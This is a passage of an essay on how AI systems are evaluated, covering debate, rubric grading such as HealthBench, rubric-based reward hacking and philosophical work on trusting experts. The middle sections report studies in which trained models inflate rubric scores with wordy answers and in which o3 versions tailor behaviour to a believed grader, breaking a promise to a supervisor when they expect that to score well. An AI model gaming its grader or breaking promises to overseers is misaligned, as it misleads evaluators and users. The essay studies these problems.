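Another approach is to have two models argue. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they could not read. People answered 60 percent correctly unaided and 88 percent correctly after two models argued for opposite answers. The debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real. This is probably close to the best case for debate, because questions such as whether a drug is safe rarely have a text that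 settles them.

Evaluators can also divide the work into pieces small enough to check. In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise books by summarising short passages, then summarising those summaries, and so on. A grader could check any one step without reading the whole book. The final summary can be poor even if every step passes, for instance because it omits a detail from the first chapter that seemed unimportant until the last. Assisted and divided grading both help, but they work best where each claim can be checked separately.

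### From physicians' opinions to a training reward

A rubric also divides grading, because it breaks a judgement into criteria that someone else can apply. For HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations and wrote criteria for good answers to them. The test has 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each one, and the points add up to a score. OpenAI found that this grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another.

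The physicians' judgement has become a public metric that is easy to repeat and read, but developers can game it. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so a developer can raise a model's score by making it wordier. OpenAI acknowledged this in its April 2026 safety report on GPT-5.5. It ran several models at different levels of wordiness to estimate the effect, and now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, with a matching bonus for shorter answers.

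| Model | Average length in characters | HealthBench score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

The adjustment is crude, since some answers are long because the patient needs the information, but it moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last.

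Developers can also train directly on rubrics. A second model checks each answer against the criteria, and the score serves as the reward. Researchers already use HealthBench this way. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 of its conversations for training and kept 1,000 for testing. *RubricsTree* (2026) trained and tested on conversations from a subset whose criteria physicians had strongly agreed on. Holding out some conversations for testing doesn't stop a model from learning what this kind of rubric tends to reward. At OpenAI, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers, and the company turns their comments into further rubrics, which it describes as a way of measuring its models.

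*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on a large public collection of medical rubrics and then tested it on HealthBench. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria written for each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, about whether the answer got the main decision right. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

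This happens because the score is a sum of points for separate criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and one of them is to send the patient to hospital. An answer that meets every criterion except that one scores 90 percent, while an answer that meets it and four others scores 50 percent. Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to see how the reward would change. Merely naming a relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. A model that dropped the advice and named one more item would therefore get a higher reward.

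Cutting the trained model's answers by 42 percent did not restore their quality, so a penalty for length would not have solved the problem. Grouping the same criteria and awarding a group's points only when the model met every criterion in it recovered about a third of the loss. Asking the grader for one overall verdict on the whole list recovered nearly 40 percent. The Remote Labor Index had also replaced detailed rubrics with a single verdict. The paper's own method, which adds conditions that void a group, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, well below the untrained model's 54.1.

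A stronger grader helps with a different part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained one model with a weaker grader and another with a stronger one, then used three leading models as judges to check the results. At the start, the weaker grader agreed with the judges on 83 percent of medical criteria. During training, however, the share of credits it newly awarded that all three judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With the stronger grader, that share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. An agreement rate measured on ordinary answers, like the one OpenAI reported for HealthBench, can therefore be a poor guide to how the grader will perform once a model has trained against it.

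Even with the stronger grader, the judges' verdict depended on whether they used the rubric. They preferred the trained model's answers on 86 percent of medical questions when they used it, but preferred the original model's on 78 percent when they didn't, mainly because the trained model's answers were wordier, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight went to including things and only 9 percent to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Experts can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways an answer might go wrong.

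The judges in both studies were language models, and the training rubrics were largely machine-made, so neither study directly tests how well doctors' judgement resists gaming. The physicians' separate criteria did expose the damage in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which favours the experts, but the model had not been trained on those criteria. Once a developer trains on them too, evaluators will need a third set to check for the same damage.

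### When a model works out what the grader wants

A specialist who changes her mind is harder to train against than a fixed rubric, but this protection would be weaker if models learned a general habit of working out what their grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for that habit in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training.

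A model that optimizes for its grader's approval and one that optimizes for helping its user behave alike whenever the grader rewards helpful work, so researchers could not tell them apart by observation alone. Instead, they gave the models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which said that the automatic grader favoured one style of code and OpenAI's leadership favoured the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy wrote in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader.

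Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the trend was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Behavior changed much less between versions in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

Højmark and colleagues then studied honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

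| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version is more honest than the other when it predicts that honesty will score well, but much less honest when it predicts otherwise. An expert who tested it in the first case would judge it favourably. The invented grader was automated, and nobody has shown that the model adapts to human experts in the same way. If it does, replacing a benchmark with a panel would leave the model just as inclined to tailor its answers to whoever grades them. A panel's unpredictability would still help somewhat, but a capable model can predict what a doctor would like to read without information about that particular doctor.

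### Nguyen's dilemma

Evaluators could try to avoid all this by never writing their criteria down, and Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* explains what outsiders gain and lose by allowing that. Outsiders ask experts to justify their decisions, but many of an expert's reasons make sense only to someone with the same training. A good paediatrician can tell at a glance from the combination of a baby's colour, movement and eye contact that it is ill, but may be unable to explain how. Having to justify their decisions to outsiders therefore puts experts under pressure to find reasons that outsiders will accept.

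In the mildest case, experts decide as before and invent a respectable reason afterwards. If outsiders can check the reasons, experts limit themselves to decisions they can defend in public. In the worst case, they come to care about the public reason itself. Nguyen's example is the National Endowment for the Arts, an American agency that funds artists. Members of Congress suspected favouritism and complained that the plays it supported had sold few tickets. The agency could have answered that the plays were daring or original, but Congress couldn't distinguish a sincere judgement from a favour to a friend. An agency that came to agree with the complaint would start choosing plays for their ticket sales.

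HealthBench's criteria face a similar pressure because physicians must express their judgements as things a language model can check for in a text. "Advises the parent to seek urgent care" can be checked this way, but a physician's sense that the whole answer would needlessly frighten a parent may be lost.

Leaving experts alone doesn't solve the problem either, because privacy protects bias and corruption as well as skill, and outsiders can't tell them apart. Appointing expert regulators doesn't help, since the public must then decide whether to trust the regulators or make them explain themselves. Nguyen thinks every option has drawbacks, but that those of close scrutiny are worth accepting when the stakes are high and corruption is likely. Both conditions arguably hold when developers choose their own evaluators.

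Meehl's findings count against part of this argument. Nguyen assumes that experts lose something valuable when they have to follow explicit rules, yet in most of Grove's comparisons explicit rules did as well as experts or better. The two can be partly reconciled, because the formulas succeeded at predicting events that anyone could later verify, whereas Nguyen's strongest cases are about what counts as good art or a good education. AI evaluation includes both kinds of question. Experts should probably accept a formula's help in predicting whether a model will give a wrong dose, but judging whether its advice to a dying patient is kind is much closer to Nguyen's cases.

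Some fields have what Nguyen calls a *litmus test*, a success that outsiders can recognise, such as a bridge that stays up. For AI, factoring an RSA number is one such test. But outsiders can adopt a bad litmus test without realising it. For years Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities, gave high marks to those that spent little on staff and administration. Donors found this sensible, and charities cut so many staff that their work got worse.

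### A novice and two evaluators

A buyer with no simple, decisive test has to choose which expert to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and past record, and the views of other experts.

Suppose a hospital manager wants a chatbot to answer patients' messages. Evaluator A has approved it, and evaluator B reports that it misses too many emergencies. The manager can't judge their medical claims, but she can read their exchange. If B answers each of A's objections and A ignores B's, that counts somewhat in B's favour. However, B may only be better at arguing. Nguyen cites research suggesting that juries give more weight to an expert's confidence than to real expertise.

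She then learns that three other evaluators agree with A. Goldman argues that such numbers matter only to the extent that the others reached their views independently. If every evaluator is right 70 percent of the time and all five worked separately, A and B cancel out, and the other three make it about 93 percent likely that A is right. If the three reused A's test results, their agreement leaves the odds even. She would need to ask what each of them tested.

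Credentials help less in choosing an AI evaluator than in choosing a surgeon, because AI evaluators have no equivalent of a medical licence. A medical degree shows that an evaluator can recognise an emergency, but not that she knows how to test a chatbot. Comparing the evaluators' interests may not show the manager which one to trust either. If A depends on the developer for access and B advises a competitor, the manager has a reason to doubt both.

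An evaluator's track record is the most promising evidence. Goldman gives the example of an eclipse, which only a specialist can predict but anyone can see. The manager could ask both evaluators to predict how often the chatbot will miss an emergency in her own hospital's messages, then have nurses check a sample. The check still needs specialists, but she already employs them and has reason to trust them. This works poorly for rare disasters, because she might wait years for a single case. Nguyen is more pessimistic than Goldman and largely accepts Alex Guerrero's argument that the public as a whole cannot solve the problem of identifying experts.

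If buyers began to choose evaluators by their records, those records would become a public metric too. If 95 percent of products were sound, an evaluator could be right 95 percent of the time by approving every product. A manager deciding which of two disagreeing evaluators, A or B, to believe would learn more from earlier products on which they had disagreed. If B had been right about six of eight such products, she would have some reason to believe B now, although B would do at least that well about one time in seven if the two were equally good.
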